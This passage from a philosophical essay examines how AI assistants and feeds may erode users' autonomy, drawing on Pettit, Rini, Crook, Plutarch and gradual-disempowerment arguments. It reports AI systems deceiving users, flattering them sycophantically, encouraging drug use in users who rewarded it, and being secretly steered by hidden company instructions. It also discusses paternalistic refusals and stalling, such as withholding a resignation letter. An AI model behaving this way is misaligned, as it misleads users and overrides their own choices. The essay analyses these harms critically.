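Buijsman and colleagues are more concerned about people losing control over their decisions and values than about people losing skills. A programmer who can no longer write code alone, for example, may have lost little if she writes better code with AI.

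The evidence that such designs work is scattered. In one study, students reviewing each other's work gave better feedback when an AI tool prompted them. After the tool was removed, their comments became shorter and more generic. This supports designing training so that people learn to work without the tool, but the study didn't follow students for long.

Warnings alone may be a weak safeguard, since they failed with the biased writing assistant. Changing what the assistant supplies looks more promising, because random examples helped people in the number-sequence experiment.

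Friction can help or hurt depending on where designers put it. In the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, people were less likely to correct the AI when doing so took extra effort. Designers should therefore add friction to accepting advice and keep rejecting it easy. None of these experiments tested whether people's values remained their own.

### Protecting people from their own requests

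An assistant that makes the woman list her reasons before it writes her letter is also steering her. She may have spent a year thinking about those reasons and want only a letter. If the assistant becomes more cautious when she sounds upset, it is acting on a guess about her state of mind that she can't see or correct. This is paternalism, which means interfering with people's choices for their own good.

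*Situating Vulnerability* criticises two common forms of protection. Restricting emotional conversation for everyone takes support away from isolated people who benefit from it, and may drive them to systems with less oversight. Restricting it only for listed groups, such as older people or those with a psychiatric diagnosis, misses people who become vulnerable after a divorce or job loss. It also labels the listed groups as fragile, and others can use that label to justify ignoring what they say they need.

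The paper proposes that a chatbot respond to signs of a situation that puts the user's autonomy at risk, and stop treating the user as vulnerable once the situation passes. These signs include handing over important choices and looking for confirmation. The woman does both, but people also look for confirmation to check a decision they have made carefully. The proposal reduces labelling, but the system still has to interpret her behaviour, and its interpretation affects the help she gets.

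Children are a special case even on this view. A chatbot may shape what they expect from relationships before they can question it, and the effect often won't show in what they type. That is a reason for age-based rules, but it doesn't justify similar rules for adults.

The EU guidelines allow a surprising amount of hidden influence when its aims are good. For example, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking falls outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause significant harm. In another example, people freely agree to learn a language through subliminal techniques, and the guidelines don't class this as manipulative. For anyone who cares about autonomy, consent justifies hidden influence much better than a good result does. The language learners resemble Christman's man who hires a hypnotist, but smokers who hadn't agreed to the method could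 object to being influenced without their knowledge, even if they were glad to have stopped.

So one reply to the charge of paternalism is to let users choose their safeguards in advance. The woman could tell her assistant not to draft a resignation letter until she had worked out how long her savings would last. The assistant would then be enforcing her decision rather than its designers'. The popularity of Allcott and colleagues' time limits suggests people want this kind of help.

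An advance instruction can also trap her if the assistant keeps refusing after she has done the sums on paper or changed her mind. Allcott and colleagues' limits avoided part of this problem because changes took effect the next day. A similar delay would let her overrule the instruction, but not during a single bad evening. The people who most need a safeguard may never set one up. A company could turn some safeguards on by default for adults and let users switch them off. This would still steer people, but openly and in a way they could easily reverse.

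Another reply is to give people control over their own feeds. The woman could ask for fewer stories about work, or for stories by people who regretted resigning. If Shirali's model is right, even a simple button could help her steer the feed.

Controls probably work better if people have them early, because a feed can keep influencing people after they stop using it. X users, for example, kept following the activists they had found through their feed. If the woman got better settings only in the fourth month, she might still use them to fill her feed with the people whose resignation stories she had come to enjoy.

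## Is serving and steering at once a distinct risk, or a set of familiar ones?

People can protect themselves through settings, complaints and consent only if they can tell when something is wrong. The best argument that AI poses a distinct risk to autonomy is that a system can weaken this ability while doing what its user asks.

### The argument from approval

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

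1. Engineers train the system to increase some measure of users' approval, such as clicks, viewing time or good ratings.
2. What the system shows or tells people can change what they approve of.
3. The measure rises by the same amount whether the system has served a user better or made her easier to please.
4. Her satisfaction is therefore weaker evidence that the system serves her well than it would be if the system couldn't affect it.
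5. Her consent is weaker evidence too, because she keeps giving it partly because she is satisfied.
6. So the system could reduce her self-government without lying to her, compelling her or making her unhappy, and neither she nor the company would see the usual warning signs.

The first three premises describe the incentive in the invented feed to hook users as well as please them. Whether this makes satisfaction weaker evidence of good service depends on how often badly served users end up satisfied. Suppose an assistant serves 700 of its 1,000 users well and 300 badly, and 90% of the well-served users are satisfied. If 30% of the badly served users are satisfied too, there are 720 satisfied users, and 88% of them are well served. Now suppose the assistant changes people's standards, so that 75% of the badly served users are satisfied. Then there are 855 satisfied users, and only 74% of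 them are well served. Since 70% of all users are well served, a user's satisfaction is now very little evidence that she was served well. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones.

The example also assumes that a satisfied user can be badly served, which not everyone would accept. If autonomy only requires being satisfied with one's motives, as Frankfurt came to think, then a satisfied user is autonomous no matter how she became satisfied. The argument works only with an account like Christman's, in which autonomy depends on how she came to approve of her motives, or a relational account, in which it depends on her circumstances.

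### A system that doesn't look like an opponent

Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, gives another reason to think the risk is new. People recognise agents by cues such as a body, movement that starts by itself, and behaviour that reliably reaches a goal. A runner who meets a growling stray dog slows down or changes her route because she sees at once that its aims may conflict with hers. A video recommender has no body and does nothing until someone opens the app, so viewers don't take the same care with it. Yet it pursues its target effectively, learns from a great deal of data and adapts to each viewer, and these abilities make an opponent hard to deal with.

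Crook sets four conditions for this mismatch to help explain a harm:

- The person suffers the harm because she acts against her own considered goals while using the system.
- The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her doing so.
- The harm would have been smaller if the system had lacked its abilities.
- The harm would have been smaller if she had recognised the system as an agent.

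Crook thinks that overuse of video and social media plausibly meets all four, but concedes that the last is the most contentious. The evidence for it comes from studies in which people responded differently to software depending on what the researchers called it. The experiment with time limits gives some reason for doubt, because its participants already knew they used their apps too much, and knowing hadn't solved the problem. Perhaps they blamed themselves or their phones, and would have been more careful if they had thought of the feed as working against them. But warnings didn't protect people from the biased writing assistant either.

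The argument also fits feeds better than chatbots, because people readily treat a chatbot as someone. Users who say goodbye to a companion chatbot twice to avoid hurting its feelings are not overlooking an agent. Crook replies that overestimating and underestimating a system's agency both misjudge it. That is reasonable, but it replaces the specific claim that people are not on guard because they don't notice an agent with the much looser claim that they are confused about agency.

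### The danger of being obeyed

Rini (2023) argues in *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps* that the risk to autonomy begins with the user's power over the chatbot. Rini works in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, for whom autonomy means governing oneself by reasons. An "autonomy trap" is a relationship that tempts someone to give orders without giving reasons, until she loses the habit of having reasons at all.

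The idea comes from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who watched boys playing marbles. Children who helped make the rules followed them better than younger children who thought of rules as coming from above. Piaget concluded that autonomy develops only between people who have to justify themselves to each other. Rini takes from him the point that authority is also bad for the person who has it. Someone who never has to explain her orders can act on any impulse, and her self-control weakens from lack of use. Raising small children is the original example of an autonomy trap, because parents have to give them orders. Good parents gradually replace the orders with discussion.

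Chatbots are the same sort of trap because they don't grow up and companies build them to do as they're told. Rini considers an apparent exception from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. It had avoided such talk until he pressed it to play an unfiltered "shadow self", so it was still doing as it was told.

If Rini is right, a chatbot could damage its user's autonomy without changing any of her opinions, which would make the trap quite different from manipulation. But Piaget's observations of children don't show that adults lose self-control by giving orders, and Rini has no data on people who use chatbots. A user may also get better answers by explaining what she wants and why, which is practice in giving reasons. And some newer assistants are less obedient, like those that resisted the executive in Yang's experiment.

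Rini proposes that we treat chatbots, at least sometimes, as if they were autonomous, by asking for their opinions, inviting them to disagree, and taking their arguments seriously. Rini raises the objection that chatbots are likely to be puppets that powerful people use to control others, so listening to them is risky. Rini answers that a salesperson on commission is in much the same position, yet we can reason with one while staying on our guard, and that bad motives behind an argument should come out when we challenge it. The persuasion experiments make this hard to believe, because participants were poor at noticing an AI's false claims.

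### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known defender of the view that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it. Pettit calls this domination, which means living under someone's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) draws on the same tradition when he describes a free person as not "subject to the arbitrary power of another".

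Suppose the company that owns the woman's assistant has never tried to influence her. It could still, at any time, add a hidden instruction telling the assistant to talk her out of resigning, much as Velez and colleagues secretly told theirs to argue about basic income. She would have no way of finding out. On Pettit's view, the company's power to do this is already a wrong, and the company is responsible for it, not the software, which has no power of its own over her.

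She can switch to another assistant, which helps, but if every company has the same hidden power, she can choose only which one has it over her. That power may not amount to much, since the assistant in that experiment hardly changed anyone's mind, but nobody has tested how far a company could influence a decision that its user raises every evening. The law also limits the company's power, but the EU's ban applies only where significant harm is likely, so it leaves plenty of room for steering.

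Domination is distinct from deception, manipulation, addiction and dependence, because someone can suffer it without suffering any of them. It also needs a different remedy. The woman would need a right to see her assistant's instructions and to be told when they changed, as well as an easy way to leave, all without having to prove that she was harmed. But domination is an old wrong. Wives lived under it when husbands controlled their property, and so do workers whose employers can dismiss them on a whim.

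### One harm at a time

A sceptic can go through the findings about AI one by one and ask what a new category would add.

| What happened | Familiar description | What is left over |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot said it had booked a trip when it hadn't | Deception | Nothing |
| A chatbot encouraged drug use, but only in users who rewarded it | Manipulation of vulnerable people | Nobody had planned it |
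| People scrolled for longer than they had wanted to | Addiction, or weak self-control | Nothing |
| People relied on an assistant to write their romantic messages | Dependence | Some later felt that the messages weren't really theirs |
| A biased writing assistant changed the opinions of people who had been warned | Persuasion or manipulation, depending on the definition | A warning didn't help |
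| The woman took up the word "outgrown" | Ordinary influence | Perhaps nothing, if this isn't a wrong |

The sceptic has a strong case here, because most of what the familiar descriptions leave out is how a harm came about or why it was hard to prevent. Those details may be important without being a further harm.

The argument shows only that familiar terms cover many of the known cases, not that they cover every way of losing autonomy. Klenk and Hancock warn against assuming that every loss of autonomy results from manipulation. They think people can plausibly lose autonomy in other ways, although they don't work out an example.

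Official reports have begun to treat autonomy as a subject of its own. A UN panel of 40 scientists and other experts names it in one of the seven headings of its preliminary report, alongside flourishing and child safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses it separately from manipulation. But most of that discussion covers declining skill, too much trust in automated answers, and emotional dependence, so a sceptic could classify nearly all of it as dependence.

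The sceptic can also point to people who have always both served and shaped others. Advertisers are a weak example, because viewers don't give them orders. Parents are a closer one, but they aren't trained on their children's ratings, and they usually care how their children turn out.

Therapy is an even closer precedent. A client pays and chooses what to talk about, while the therapist influences how the client sees herself and judges the therapy. Her satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that the therapy is working, as in the argument from approval. Many societies have responded with training, supervision and professional rules that apply even when clients are satisfied. This precedent counts against calling the problem new, but it also suggests that ordinary consumer protection isn't enough.

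### Plutarch's flatterer

The closest precedent is the courtier. Around AD 100, the Greek writer Plutarch addressed an essay on flattery to a nobleman called Philopappus. According to the introduction to the Perseids edition, *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur*, the essay is about skilled flatterers who win the confidence of great men and then influence them for the worse, rather than poor hangers-on.

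Plutarch's flatterer is both puppet and puppet master. He carries out any order, however shameful, and gains power by doing so. Plutarch blamed flatterers for leading Alexander the Great to destroy three of his own companions and to put himself in the hands of men who dressed him up and worshipped him like an idol.

Plutarch also anticipated the problem that satisfaction poses. In a passage hosted by the Perseus digital library, he raises the objection that a flatterer and a friend seem impossible to tell apart, since both please and praise us and the flatterer is often more obliging. The opening of *How to know a flatterer from a friend*, also on Perseus, partly blames the victims, whose self-love makes them bad judges of themselves and leads them to flatter themselves before anyone else does.

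He offers several tests, which appear in later chapters on Perseus and in the Perseids edition. They give mixed results for AI:

- **Will he refuse a shameful order?** A friend will. Plutarch quotes the Athenian general Phocion, who told a ruler, "You cannot use me as both friend and flatterer". Chatbots refuse some requests, but mostly because their makers have ruled them out. An assistant that won't help with a crime may still agree with everything its user says about her manager.
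- **Does he criticise real faults?** A flatterer makes a show of frankness but avoids the mistakes that matter. An assistant could likewise correct the woman's spelling and praise her hopeless business plan.
- **How does he treat her other friends?** A flatterer drives them away. Plutarch compares him to a painter who had made a wretched picture of cockerels and told his servant to keep real ones away from it. Software has no jealousy, but some users of AI companions became less willing to see friends, who couldn't always answer at once.

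Plutarch also warned that harsh criticism at the wrong moment drives people back to their flatterers. Companies that make their assistants more critical could likewise lose users to assistants that agree with them.

There are at least five differences between a flatterer and an AI system, and they don't all make AI more dangerous.

| Difference | Flatterer | AI system | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
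| Scale | Works on one great man at a time | Talks to hundreds of millions of people | Raises the total harm, but not the harm to any one person |
| Availability | Sleeps, travels and gets bored | Answers at any hour | Raises it, by leaving less room for other voices |
| Personal data | Knows what he has seen and heard | Can use records of clicks and past conversations | Unclear; in experiments on political persuasion, personal details added little |
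| Stake of its own | Wants money and favour | Wants nothing, though its owner wants revenue | Mixed; it has no grudge against her friends, but also no motive that might give it away |
| Copies | Each flatterer is different | One model is behind millions of conversations | Mixed; everyone gets the same bias, but engineers can test for it and correct it for everyone at once |

Because the assistant has no stake, its flattery is harder to detect. Plutarch expected people to catch a flatterer by working out what he was after. The woman can't do this with her assistant, which has nothing to gain and flatters her because the people who rated its responses in training liked being flattered.

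### Kind, mechanism and degree

The risk is distinct in kind only if making someone's approval unreliable wrongs her even when nobody deceives her or exploits a weakness and she ends up no worse off. This seems doubtful. A good music teacher changes what a pupil enjoys, including what she thinks of the lessons, and we don't usually think the pupil has been wronged. To find a wrong in the woman's case, we have to add something, perhaps that she would have objected if she had understood how the assistant was influencing her, or that its owner could steer her whenever it liked. Christman and Pettit described those problems in work that wasn't about AI. The risk is therefore not a new kind of wrong. But deception, manipulation, addiction and dependence don't fully cover it, so rules written only for those four would miss part of it.

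The case for a distinct mechanism is better. It depends on whether training on approval can produce steering that nobody chose. An assistant adapts to what one person has just said, in ways shaped by strangers' ratings, and nobody has to intend the result. A sceptic can say that markets have always done this, since tabloids discovered that outrage sold without needing a theory of why. But a tabloid printed the same front page for everyone, and a flatterer who adapted to one listener generally knew that he was flattering. The experiments that trained chatbots on simulated users produced steering that was both tailored to the individual and unintended, and the flattering version of GPT-4o suggests that something similar can happen in a real product.

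This also explains why considering the harms one at a time can mislead. The new mechanism may not add a harm, but it can make the familiar ones harder to notice. People usually discover that advice was bad because they come to dislike the results or the adviser. If an assistant also influences what they like, they take longer to discover bad advice and may never do so.

AI could differ in degree by reaching more people or by affecting each of them more strongly. The greater reach is certain. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Among 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people, though ChatGPT may not have caused the attachment. It is much less certain that AI affects each person more strongly, since some measured effects on individuals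 were large and others barely detectable.

Small effects matter most to society when they all point the same way, for example towards one political party. A sycophantic model reinforces what each person already thinks, so its effects may largely cancel out in an average. The effect on one person can still be large, as it was for the man who became certain that he was trapped in a false universe.

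### From one person to everyone

Small losses can also add up within one life. *Offloading Ourselves*, Boyd's founding document for an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, describes how the writer Meghan O'Rourke began using ChatGPT to cope with a chronic illness. At first she felt that it restored her agency. Each step was sensible, but she relied on it more and more, and trained it to imitate her style, until it seemed that "a ghost with silky syntax had colonized my brain". Boyd also describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student who uses AI to describe her surroundings and to write mathematics exercises in a format her screen reader can handle. She says it has given her independence, so heavy reliance on AI can evidently strengthen autonomy as well as weaken it.

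Some writers fear that gradual losses could end in catastrophe for everyone. Krook argues that losing autonomy is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, even if AI always acts in people's best interests. His argument rests on four assumptions:

1. People are autonomous, and nothing could compensate them for losing their autonomy.
2. AI will become better than people at a wide range of tasks.
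3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until making their own no longer makes sense because the results are worse.
4. Institutions will then favour AI's decisions and resist human ones.

Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over someone's life for their own good. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under one. He also imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a friend's birthday party because the roads are wet.

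The assumption about AI's abilities is the easiest to accept. The claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is much harder to accept, because people accept partial losses all the time. A sailor, for example, may give up most of her choices for six months in return for good pay. Krook supports the claim with the example of American slaveholders, who called their slaves happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. But Douglass was denying that slaves were happy, so his answer doesn't explain what is wrong if people under AI's guidance really are content. Pettit's account does better here, because on his view a contented person can still be dominated.

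Deciding for oneself still has a point when better advice is available. A woman who takes an excellent adviser's suggestion still governs herself if she knows what she wants and could have said no. Some results are also better partly because she chose them, which is how Scanlon thought about choosing his own furniture.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the institutions. Spears couldn't overrule her guardian because a court had taken away her legal power to do so, and convenience alone doesn't take that power away from anyone. Krook relies for this assumption on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which makes a rather different argument.

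Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work and the taxes come from AI companies' profits, this dependence ends. Companies that replaced people would also gain money to influence politics and culture, making the change harder to stop. In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy goes. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

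None of this requires AI to change anyone's mind. Boyd describes Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana. Two months before his parole hearing, officials told him that a risk score had made him ineligible and that he could do nothing to change it. The score came from a simple algorithm, far less sophisticated than a chatbot. Alexander still had his own values and could still reason about his life, but he had lost any influence over a decision that mattered greatly to him.

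So people could govern their own minds but have no power, or hold power after their assistants have shaped what they want. To get from the woman's case to a catastrophe, one has to assume that AI will replace people in most kinds of work, that the economy, politics and culture will all stop serving human interests at the same time, and that nobody will be able to reverse this. Evidence about flattery or feeds doesn't directly support any of these assumptions.

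Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios leave out resistance. In the two he examines most closely, one by Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes things worse. Real societies argue about new technology, organise against it and sometimes change course. What they do depends on how they interpret events as well as on the events themselves. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. Similarly, fear of AI could set off a political conflict long before AI had the abilities people feared.

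The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that pressure from one part of society would undermine resistance in another. But they don't describe in detail how a conflict would unfold, and California's new laws on chatbots and feeds show that resistance has already begun.

Influence over individuals could matter to the larger argument because resistance depends on people being dissatisfied and trusting their own judgment enough to act on it. Krook's example ended because people resisted. Fans campaigned for Spears's release, and in June 2021 she told a judge that she wanted her life back. If her guardian had been able to keep her contented, she might never have asked to be released.
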